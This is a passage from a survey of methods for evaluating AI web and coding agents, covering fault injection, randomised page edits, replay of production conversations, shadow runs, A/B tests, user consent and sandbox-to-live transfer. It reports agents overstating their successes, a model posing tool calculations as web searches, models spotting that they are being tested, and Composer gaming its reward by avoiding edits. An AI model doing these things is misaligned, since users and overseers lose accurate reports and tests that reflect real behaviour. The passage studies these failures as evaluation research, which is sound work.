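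These results measure how sensitive agents are to faults, which is different from how much faults lower success in everyday use. If a fault affects a fraction f of tasks, overall success is

(1 − f) × p₀ + f × p₁

where p₀ is the success rate without the fault and p₁ the rate with it. Using WebVoyager's 42% and 2%, a network error in 1% of tasks would lower overall success by only 0.4 points. Someone would have to measure f on ordinary connections, and a proxy can't supply it.

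Faults can also be used to train agents. The 2026 version of *WAREX* fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on runs in which an agent recovered from a failure. The model's recovery rate rose by 88.9% relative to its starting rate, which could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

### Changing one thing at a time

*WAREX* adds faults to other people's tests, while Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built both the sites and the disturbances for *StressWeb*. They used AI agents to generate ten sites, including one for restaurant reservations, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Because the sites are self-contained simulations, the disturbances are part of them and need no proxy.

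Each task runs once on a clean site and once under each of six disturbances. Scripts check a series of milestones, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly. The scores below are the average share of milestones that eight models passed.

| Version of the site | What changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Messy code | Split text, decoy elements and hidden content | 50% |
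| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Messy layout | Rotated, resized and shifted elements | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click, with notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Double click, no notice | The same change without an explanation | 26% |

Computer science graduate students passed every milestone in every version. They needed about 7 steps on the clean sites and 8 on the sites with an unexplained double-click rule. The models used 49 to 80 steps on the clean sites, and one model repeated the same action 92 times in a row under the double-click rule.

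The models also reported their own success inaccurately. In the worst condition, they reported 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. An agent that reports a booking it didn't make can be worse for a customer than one that gives up, because the customer won't look for another table.

Since the task and the rest of the site stay the same, these comparisons identify the cause of a lower score much better than a run on a live site can. But Bai and colleagues tested each disturbance separately, while a real page can have a shifting layout and a pop-up at once. Requiring a double click had the largest effect, but it is also one of the least typical changes. Double clicks are common in file managers, but few restaurant sites require one to confirm a table. The result shows that agents are slow to abandon a habit that has stopped working, but it is weaker evidence of how often they will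 fail on ordinary sites.

### Randomising prices, ratings and labels

A tester can also alter a page to study what an agent chooses. Suppose an agent buys products labelled "best seller" 70% of the time. The label may have influenced it, but best-selling products may also have better reviews, lower prices or clearer descriptions. Watching more purchases won't separate these explanations if the label and the other advantages always appear together.

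Random assignment breaks that link. The tester puts the label on a randomly chosen product and calculates

effect = P(chosen | label) − P(chosen | no label)

With enough trials, labelled and unlabelled products are alike on average in everything except the label, including qualities the tester didn't measure.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, a tool that edits a page's HTML before the agent reads it. The researchers ran it on the replica shop from WebArena, where an agent saw two similar products in separate tabs and had to add the better one to the cart. The experiment combined 50 pairs of products, 10 short messages such as "This product is a best seller!" and three conditions, with the message on one product, on the other or on neither. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models.

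In the original pairs, a message raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 13.4 percentage points. When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same price and rating, the effect rose to 53.3 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 37.2 to 55.9 points. The models seem to have relied on messages most when the products did not differ in price or rating. GPT-4.1 Nano also favoured the product it viewed first by 88.8 points, which suggests that it hardly compared the two.

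Among products with equal ratings, Llama 4 Maverick preferred the cheaper one by 93.2 points. Observation alone could not show whether the model was responding to the price or to something else about cheaper products, such as simpler descriptions. When the researchers made the displayed prices equal, the preference for the originally cheaper product disappeared, so the model had been responding to the price itself.

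Cherep and colleagues describe the models as strongly biased and more easily influenced than people. The evidence of bias is good for viewing order, which gives no information about a product's quality. It is weaker for prices and ratings, because choosing the cheaper of two equally rated products is reasonable when the customer has asked only for "the best". The human comparison used just 30 people, who chose between the products in a simpler interface. The message raised their choices by 9.9 points, and their responses to order, price and rating were too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

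Telling the models that the customer didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the messages. A developer could therefore reduce some of this influence by asking customers what they care about before the agent starts shopping.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomised more of the page, varying the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels of eight products in a mock shop. *AgentA/B* (2025) instead altered a live site, splitting 1,000 simulated shoppers between Amazon's normal filter panel and a shortened one, alongside an experiment with human shoppers. It used agents as stand-ins for people to test the page's design, whereas ABxLab studies the agents' own choices.

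### When an altered page stops being realistic

An altered price has to stay the same throughout a trial. If a tester changes $25 to $20 on a live product page, the shop's server still has $25 on record, and the agent may see the old price in the cart. It could then reasonably abandon the purchase because of a mismatch the tester created by accident. ABxLab avoids this by ending the trial when the agent adds a product to the cart. A tester who wants to study the whole purchase has to change every page that shows the price, or use a replica and change the price in its database.

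The altered page should also be one that a real shop might show. Cherep and colleagues paired products from the same category, with prices no more than 50% apart and ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale. That rules out absurd choices, but a pair with identical prices and ratings is still unusual. The 53.3-point effect for GPT-5 is therefore a good measure of the message's influence when nothing else separates the products, but not of how much it would change sales in an ordinary shop.

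Results also depend on which responses a test allows. *WAREX* added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin and had a large green button leading to a fake site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, and the other two models did so in 97 and 110. The experimenters wanted the agents to report the task as impossible straight away, whereas a shopper would probably try to close the pop-up or reload the page. The same models usually responded correctly to pop-ups that had a close button. The high click rates show that these agents could fall for an obvious trap, but a test with a visible way to dismiss the pop-up would better predict how often they would.

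An alteration may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues asked six models to classify the purpose of recorded runs from four benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the content an agent reads. On every benchmark, the models identified more than half of the runs as evaluations. The question may have raised suspicion, but on three of the benchmarks models also mentioned being tested without being asked. A tester can check for this by giving a model altered and unaltered pages from the same site and asking the same question about both. If the model calls the altered pages tests much more often, the alteration is revealing the test.

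## Testing on an agent's own users

When testers intercept traffic, they usually write the requests they give the agent themselves. A company whose agent already has customers can test it on those customers' real requests instead.

| Method | What the company does | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Gives the new agent past requests from the log | Its next reply or action | The log has replies only to the old agent's actions |
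| Shadow run | Gives the new agent a copy of each request as it arrives, and discards the output | Speed, cost, crashes and planned actions | The agent can't complete write actions |
| Gradual release | Lets the new agent serve 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone | Frequent or obvious failures | Early customers may differ from later ones |
| A/B test | Assigns customers to the old or new agent at random | The difference in any outcome the company records | It needs many customers, and some get the worse agent |

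### Why agents are hard to replay

Replay is simple for a chatbot that answers one question. The tester gives the old question to the new model and judges the answer. But an agent's log, like a set of recorded pages, covers only the route the old agent took. Suppose the old agent searched for a table at 7 p.m., found none and booked one for 8 p.m. The new agent searches for 7:30 instead. The log doesn't contain the restaurant's reply to that search because the old agent never made it, and searching now would show only current availability. The log also can't show how the customer would have answered a question the old agent didn't ask.

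Small differences between agents soon cause the new agent to depart from the log. If it has a 90% chance of choosing the logged action at each step, it has only a 12% chance of following the log for 20 steps.

Statisticians can sometimes avoid the problem by reweighting the log. They keep the old runs but give more weight to those that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run is

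w = Π π_new(action) / π_old(action)

where π is the probability that an agent takes the logged action, and Π means multiplying the ratios for all the steps. This works well for one-step choices, such as which headline to show a reader. Over a long task, the ratios multiply. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged steps, the run gets a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. At a ratio of 0.8, the weight is about 0.01. A few runs can then determine the whole result.

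The useful sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by the average of w². Suppose the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, independently of the other steps. For a 20-step task, the average of w² is then 1.25²⁰, or about 87, so 10,000 logged runs give a useful sample size of only about 115. For a 40-step task, the useful sample size is about one. Reweighting also can't evaluate an action that the old agent never took.

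### OpenAI's production evaluations

OpenAI avoids most of the problem in ordinary chats by replaying a single reply. In December 2025, three of its researchers described "production evaluations", which aim to anticipate misbehaviour without the model noticing that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which they published with several colleagues in June 2026, describes a successor called deployment simulation.

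The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after each chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and a language model to count 20 known kinds, such as lying about what a tool returned. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic to check how well the first count predicted it. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

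When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations. The traditional tests were easier to recognise partly because they contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But the similar rates for replayed and real conversations are good evidence that replay adds few clues of its own.

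OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast of how often a behavior would occur after release was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

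The researchers had also predicted that their method would beat a simple rule, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The method did better than the rule on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. In 11 categories, the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the method beat the rule on 8 of them. OpenAI can identify the categories that changed this much only after release, so this advantage is of limited help in deciding whether to release a model.

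Replay was better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least that size in categories of forbidden content, such as hate or extremism. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. OpenAI builds that set around cases its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

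Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss using public conversations instead in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* When OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough warning about chatbots, but WildChat contains no agent tasks.

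To test agents, the researchers took about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from employees' work and had GPT-5.5 continue them. GPT-5.5's new tool calls had no recorded responses, so GPT-5.4 simulated them. To make the responses realistic, GPT-5.4 could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated runs in pairs to pick out the real one. It picked the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

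A simulated booking site might give a false reply in exactly the right format, such as offering a table at 7:30 when the restaurant was full. Stronger evidence for simulation comes from replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4, which gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. But coding suits this method unusually well because the simulator can run many commands on a saved copy of the code, whereas a booking agent depends on other companies' servers, which OpenAI can't save a copy of.

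### Why a shadow agent can't press "Confirm"

A shadow agent works on current user requests and can search live websites, so it gets real search results. But if it and the deployed agent both press "Confirm" on a reservation, the restaurant receives two bookings for one party. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes the general problem that an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

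The company therefore has to block write actions, which brings back the problem of missing replies. If a customer asks for a table to be booked and the confirmation number sent to three friends, the shadow agent never receives the number. The company can either end the run there or invent a number, which makes the rest of the run a simulation.

On sites that hold a table for whoever selects it first, the shadow agent might take the last table from the real agent. The customer talks only to the real agent, so the shadow agent never gets answers to its own questions. Shadow runs are best for finding crashes, measuring speed and cost, and seeing what the new agent would do up to its first write action.

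### Gradual releases and A/B tests

In a gradual release, the new agent's actions take effect, but only for a few customers at first. If the agent makes a serious error in one task per 1,000, it will make about five in a first stage of 5,000 tasks. The company can then withdraw it before it makes about 500 errors in 500,000 tasks, but only if someone notices the early ones. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a language model to detect and diagnose unexpected failures from how users respond.

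A gradual release may not compare the old and new agents fairly. The first customers to get the new agent may be enthusiasts who volunteered, or it may start in a quiet week when restaurants have more free tables. An A/B test deals with both problems by running the two agents at the same time and choosing at random which customers get each one.

The number of tasks needed in each group, or arm, is about

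n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the current success rate and δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real change of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 60% to 62%, the company needs

n ≈ 16 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.02² = 9,600

tasks in each arm. Detecting a rise of one point would take four times as many. The formula assumes independent tasks, so 9,600 tasks from 500 regular customers would provide less information. And if the company measures success by customer ratings and only 5% of tasks get one, it needs 192,000 tasks in each arm.

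The benefit of a new feature is also hard to detect if it helps with only some requests. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested a search function that finds code by its meaning. According to AI Engineer, users with large codebases kept 2.6% more of the agent's code when the agent had this function. That average included many requests that hardly needed the search, so the benefit for the others may have been much larger. If a feature helps with one request in ten, its average effect is a tenth of what it would be if it helped equally with every request, and the test needs about 100 times as many tasks unless the company can pick out the relevant requests.

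Measuring rare failures takes even larger samples. Suppose the old agent makes an unauthorised purchase in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and the new one does so in 2. With the average of the two rates as p, the formula gives about 240,000 tasks in each arm. The new agent would make about 48 unauthorised purchases during the test and the old one 24. If the company only wants to be 95% sure that the new agent's rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tasks without an unauthorised purchase.

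Replay avoids testing on customers, but it can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To study failures that rare, a developer has to create situations that make them more likely.

### Two developers' own A/B tests

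All Hands AI, which develops the open-source coding agent OpenHands, worked with Carnegie Mellon University to run A/B tests on the agent's users. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users. Each new conversation got one version of the agent at random, and each comparison ran for two to three weeks. Users could rate the agent from one to five stars whenever it stopped working, but they rated only about 5% of sessions.

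Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded finished code. They then calculated

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 5.9% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rated GPT-5 7.8% lower than Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 had scored higher on six of seven coding benchmarks. Showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3.1%.

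The predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of almost 40%. For the two Claude models, the interval shrank from [−4.0%, 11.8%] to [2.0%, 8.1%], which turned an inconclusive result into a significant one. This gain looks too large, so the wider interval is safer to rely on. The best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings, which should narrow an interval by about 4%. The model may have been trained on some of the same ratings it was later used to adjust, which would make the new intervals too narrow.

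A second weakness is that users chose whether to rate the agents, even though the company assigned the agents at random. Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5, which suggests that some gave up early. GPT-5's average rating would be too high if those users were less likely to leave a rating, and too low if they were more likely to leave an angry one. A company can avoid this bias by measuring something it can observe in every session.

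Cursor tests its coding agent, Composer, on its own users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that trains the agent on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The account gives no sample size or confidence interval, so readers can't tell how reliable these small changes are.

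An agent can also improve such a measure without becoming more useful. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. They changed the reward after noticing that it was making fewer edits. Similarly, a booking agent could raise the share of its bookings that customers keep by refusing every difficult request, so the company should also record how many requests end in a booking.

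### Building tests from companies' work

Many companies don't have enough customers for an A/B test. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies linked to a startup accelerator. Only six used A/B tests to improve their products, and 17 had little confidence that an update had made their product better. Most of the companies were young, so larger firms may do more testing.

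As an alternative, *AlphaEval* provides 94 tasks based on work that seven companies wanted agents to do. The researchers spent about a month with each company because the companies' first descriptions of tasks often left out the difficult part. One company asked for Word documents to be converted into a data format, but the work turned out to require four linked steps of reasoning about a clinical trial. The researchers deliberately kept some of this vagueness in the final tasks.

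In one task, the agent reads 24 internship applications and chooses six people to interview. A script compares its choices with the company's own shortlist. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 64.4 out of 100, in the Claude Code harness, and scored 53.5 in Codex. No agent scored above 39 on the hiring tasks, though low scores there may partly reflect debatable choices by the company.

Lu and colleagues interpret the 64.4 as a substantial gap between research and production. Their experiment doesn't measure that gap, because they ran every task in a sandbox and didn't compare the scores with the same agents' results for paying customers. The tasks have realistic content, but each one consists of an instruction, files and a grading script. A good agent might need to ask the company what it means by "passion for cutting-edge technology", and the test doesn't include anyone who can answer.

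### Simulated users and real people

A tester can use a language model to play the customer and answer such questions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to the agent. They recruited 451 people to play the customer and compared them with 31 language models in the same role, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

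The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with a simulated customer. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 figures, so it overstates the typical gap, but the agent also succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A person might write only "need to change my flight", and the agent then has to ask which flight. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. These differences probably explain some of the gap in success, but Zhou and colleagues didn't vary them one at a time to check.

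They also created an index of how closely a simulator resembled people, where 100 is a perfect match. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, telling GPT-5-mini how real customers act made some of its behavior more humanlike but lowered its index score from 70.9 to 64.6.

Of the runs that the benchmark marked as failures, the people playing customers judged 70.6% successful. Either judgment may be wrong, since the benchmark's scripts can reject good solutions and customers can believe a false report of success.

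Even the human results may be too favourable to the agent, because the participants were paid to act out written instructions and did not risk missing a real flight. A company can still use simulated customers to reject weak versions of the agent cheaply, then test the remaining ones with people.

### Whether users have agreed to the experiment

An A/B test can give customers a worse agent without their knowledge. OpenHands users had opted in to having statistical data collected and analyzed. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allowed it to use their data to improve models, and it removed identifying details first. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss consent.

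A customer's permission to analyse her data covers replay better than it covers an A/B test. Replay can affect her privacy, but it doesn't change the service she received. In an A/B test, an experimental agent may email her employer or spend her money. A customer who agreed to statistical use of her data hasn't clearly agreed to those actions, even if data protection law allows the records to be analysed.

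Defenders of A/B tests reply that companies routinely change their products without asking users, and that a test at least shows whether the change was good. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. The objection to randomly comparing two versions of an agent is weak if both seem equally safe and differ only in how they sort restaurants.

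The case for asking users for explicit consent is much stronger when the company is testing for harm. A developer that runs a trial to learn whether a new agent makes unauthorised purchases already suspects that it might. Terms of service are a poor basis for consent in such a case. For a 2014 Facebook study, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to study their emotions and relied on the site's data policy as consent. The journal that published the study later expressed concern about it.

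A company can ask customers before enrolling them in a test, let them leave the test without losing the service, and refund any losses. It can also require both versions of the agent to get the customer's approval before every payment. The company can then count how often each version tried to overspend without the customer losing money.

Asking for consent affects the results, because people who agree to try an experimental agent may be more patient or more skilled than those who refuse. If the company randomises only among those who agree, the comparison is fair for them, but its result may not hold for everyone else.

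## How well sandbox results predict live results

Tests on real users are slow and can cost those users money, so a developer would usually prefer to run the agent in a replica and trust the result. Whether that works depends on what the developer wants to predict. Transfer is the extent to which results in one setting predict results in another, and it can mean at least four things:

| What transfers | What it means | Who needs it |
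|---|---|---|
| Success rate | An agent that passes 60% of tasks in the replica passes about 60% live | A company deciding whether an agent is good enough to release |
| Ranking | The agent that does better in the replica also does better live | A customer choosing between agents |
| Causes of failure | The agent fails for the same reasons in both | An engineer deciding what to fix |
| Benefit of a change | New training or instructions help by about the same amount in both | A developer who trains agents in replicas |

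Suppose two restaurant agents score 80% and 70% in a replica, and 50% and 40% live. The replica correctly predicts which agent does better live, but not how often either succeeds. Or suppose an agent scores 60% in both settings, but fails in the replica only because it picks the wrong date and fails live only because sites block it. Fixing the date errors will greatly improve its replica score but leave its live score unchanged.

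### Three models on 70 real tasks

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tedious tasks for four of WebArena's replicas, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. Students who tried a selection of them got 50.2% right. The researchers then wrote 70 similar tasks for real websites and gave them to three models. GPT-4o solved 3.4% of the replica tasks and 5.7% of the live ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-5 48.3% and 31.4%.

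Miyai and colleagues stress that the three models ranked in the same order on the live sites and in the replicas, but this is weak evidence that rankings transfer. Three models have only six possible orders, so unrelated live results would match the replica ranking one time in six by chance. Sorting the models by release date also gives the same order, without any testing.

The live scores correspond to 4 tasks for GPT-4o, 17 for Gemini and 22 for GPT-5. Even if GPT-5 solved every task that Gemini solved, the two would differ on only five tasks, and if they were equally good, one of them would win all five by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence that GPT-5 is better is weaker if each model solved some tasks that the other didn't. Both models clearly beat GPT-4o, as most people would have expected.

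The sandbox success rates didn't carry over to the real sites, where the two stronger models each scored about a third lower. But the live tasks were new and may have been harder. In the replicas, the agents also received tips on using each site, such as where to find past orders, that wouldn't apply to other sites. Miyai and colleagues mention that many real sites blocked the agents and that changing content made answers hard to check, but they don't report how many failures came from either problem.

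Real sites are unstable, which is a good reason to measure progress in replicas, where results are easier to repeat. But this doesn't show that an agent that improves in replicas will improve by a similar amount on real sites.

### Comparisons that change too much at once

ClawBench (Zhang and colleagues) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that strong performance on existing benchmarks does not transfer to everyday tasks on live websites. The evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 33.3% of ClawBench's tasks, although it had done much better on benchmarks such as WebArena and the desktop-software benchmark OSWorld.

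The tasks, harness and judge changed along with the websites. The harness alone could account for much of the gap, because Sonnet later scored 56.9% on the same 153 live tasks with a different harness. ClawBench's tasks also all require the agent to submit something, which many older benchmarks seldom do. Agents might also have scored low on a replica if its tasks were job applications and checkouts. ClawBench is good evidence that success on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee success on another, but it doesn't show that the use of replicas caused the gap.

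Results can differ just as much between two live benchmarks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue and colleagues had people judge six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's Operator passed 61.3% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Browser Use passed 30.0%, compared with the 89% its developers had reported. Browser Use was therefore two points ahead of Operator on WebVoyager, but Operator scored about twice as high on Online-Mind2Web.

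One reason is that WebVoyager's tasks are easier. Xue and colleagues built an agent that only typed one query into Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, and only 3% of the hardest tasks in the second sample. For their main test, they also told the agents not to use Google, which removed the shortcut.

The judging differed as well. WebVoyager's automatic judge, which Browser Use relied on for its 89%, often passed runs in which the agent falsely reported success. Judging methods can change the results even when the websites stay the same. Xue and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, in which people and scripts graded the same agents' runs on WebArena. People passed 55.1% of the runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the scripts passed 30.8%. GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL when people graded the runs (42.3% to 33.3%),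 but lower when scripts did (25.6% to 29.5%).

Even the same model can get quite different scores on the same live benchmark. GPT-5 scored 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. *WebHarbor* cites another team's figure of 57.7%, in a comparison that excludes blocked runs.

Browser Use scored 59 points lower on one live benchmark than on another, while GPT-5 scored 17 points lower on real sites than on WebChoreArena's replicas. A 17-point gap between a replica and a live benchmark that use different tasks and judges is therefore weak evidence of how much using a replica affects scores.

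### The same sites, copied and live

A better comparison uses the same sites in both settings. *WebHarbor* reports scores for four agents on WebVoyager's 15 live sites and on its own replicas of them.

| Agent | Live | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |

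The four agents rank in the same order in both settings. Four agents have 24 possible orders, so a chance match is less likely than in WebChoreArena. Release date or size wouldn't have predicted this order, since one of the two smallest models came first. This is better evidence that rankings transfer than WebForge's comparison, which shared only two models with a live benchmark.

However, the replica results didn't predict the size of the leads. Orchard-4B was 18.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 on the live sites but only 3.8 points ahead on the replicas. A customer who needed a ten-point improvement to switch to Orchard would therefore make the wrong choice based on the replicas. The top three agents also scored so close on the replicas that a slightly different set of tasks could have changed their order.

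*WebHarbor* attributes the higher replica scores to the absence of outdated content and blocked access. These problems probably explain only part of the difference. If they had made the same live tasks impossible for every agent, the best agent would have lost the most points, because it would otherwise have solved more of those tasks. But the best agent, Orchard-4B, lost the fewest. Perhaps some agents were blocked more often than others, or GPT-5.1 had trouble with features that the replicas lack.

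Another possible explanation is that the tests differed in more than the sites. The live score for Qwen3-VL-4B is identical to one that *WebHarbor* elsewhere attributes to another team. If that team ran the live test, the date and harness details may also have differed.

### Whether agents fail for the same reasons

Some causes of failure appear on both live websites and replicas. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web involved a filter or sorting option that it had applied wrongly or left out, and 19.6% involved navigation. Miyai and colleagues found that GPT-5 made similar mistakes in WebArena's replicas. It failed to sort by date, ignored price filters and answered before opening all the relevant pages. An engineer could plausibly find and fix such mistakes in a replica.

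The evidence is only suggestive, because the two teams studied different agents and tasks, and Miyai and colleagues don't say how often each mistake occurred. A replica could produce the same kinds of failure as live use but in different proportions, so an engineer might spend months fixing a mistake that hardly matters in live use.

Replicas reproduce an agent's own mistakes better than failures caused by the site's owner, such as blocking the agent. In WebChoreArena's replicas, GPT-4o reached the page it needed in 56% to 81% of tasks, depending on the site, but completed only 2% to 6%, so it failed more often at the chore than at finding the page. Getting better at the chore, for example by counting more accurately, won't help an agent on a live site that blocks it.

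It is harder to predict whether a replica would reveal the hesitation that Zhang and colleagues found. In many failed runs, six of their eight models reached the final confirmation step but never submitted the request. A replica with a "Confirm" button could reveal this if the agent stopped because it misunderstood the page or ran out of time. But if the agent stopped to avoid spending someone's money, it might press the button on a site it took for a copy.

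### Training in replicas and testing on live sites

Replicas are useful for training if agents that improve in them also improve on real sites, even if their scores on the two differ.

*WebHarbor* tests this with a small model of about 4 billion parameters. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. The model practised 2,288 tasks on replicas of 123 sites. The team compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model with the same method, but on 2,102 tasks across 704 live sites.

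| Test | Setting | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Live | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebHarbor's test set, graded by scripts | Replica | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| WebArena, 226 tasks | Replica | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |

The first two tests used real websites, although most of the tasks were to find information and the scores exclude blocked runs. Training on replicas raised the scores by 21.0 and 23.4 points. The training set included copies of most Online-Mind2Web sites, with different tasks, but none of the 15 WebVoyager sites. Since the gains were similar, the model probably learned skills that also work on sites it has never practised on.

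The exact size of the gain is less certain because the live scores for the starting model and OpenWebRL-4B come from the other team's paper, so the conditions may have differed. A safer comparison uses 128 information-finding tasks from Online-Mind2Web for which all three models had valid runs. The replica-trained model beat the starting model by 15.1 points on those tasks. That is still a large improvement and the best evidence here that the benefit of training in replicas can carry over to live sites.

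The replica-trained model scored higher than OpenWebRL-4B in all four tests, but this doesn't show that replicas are better than live sites for training, because the model had also practised different tasks, including many with logins and bookings. The team trained only one model, so another training run might have narrowed or widened the lead.

Training on live websites raised OpenWebRL-4B's live scores by 13.9 and 20.0 points, but it scored 9.4 and 5.7 points below its starting model on the two replica tests. A developer who tested it only on replicas would have concluded that the training made it worse. The replica-trained model gained only 0.9 points on WebHarbor's own test set under script grading, or 6.0 points under grading by a model.

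Differences in the tasks may explain this better than differences in the sites. The replica tests include more bookings and account changes, while the live tests mainly involve finding facts. A model can get better at finding facts while getting worse at filling in forms. Separating the two explanations would require running the same tasks in both settings.

### From a simulated web to a real browser

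*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small agent without any websites. A language model simulated the web by predicting the page that would follow each of the agent's actions. Another model created tasks and was rewarded most for those the agent solved about half the time.

The researchers then gave the agent 150 form-filling tasks, both in the simulation and in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Chromium displayed pages that the researchers had made for the benchmark rather than live websites, so the test included working forms but no bot defences, changing content or other companies' servers.

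In the browser, a script checked whether the agent had submitted the right values and left protected fields alone. The success rate rose from 25.6% before training to 44.4% after three rounds. In the simulation, where a language model judged the runs, the rate rose from 74.9% to 79.3%. Training helped in both settings, but the simulation results did not predict the browser success rates or the size of the gain.

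The simulation accepted malformed actions that a browser rejects, and it could show a value in a field where the agent had never entered one. The untrained agent made at least one invalid action in 132 of 450 browser runs, compared with 67 for the trained agent, so part of the improvement came from learning to operate the browser. Of the untrained agent's runs that the judge passed in the simulation, about 31% had a matching success in the browser. After training, the share rose to about 54%.

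The simulation was also a poor guide to which version of the agent to keep. The first-round version scored slightly higher than the second-round version in the simulation (78.0% to 77.1%) but much lower in the browser (31.8% to 43.6%), although the browser scores varied by several points between repeated runs.

Hashmi and colleagues also trained the agent to resist prompt injection. Its success rate under attack rose from 48.1% to 57.5%, but they measured this only in the simulation. The simulation sometimes softened or left out the attacker's text, so the agent's resistance might be lower on a page an attacker fully controls.

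### Code that passes its tests

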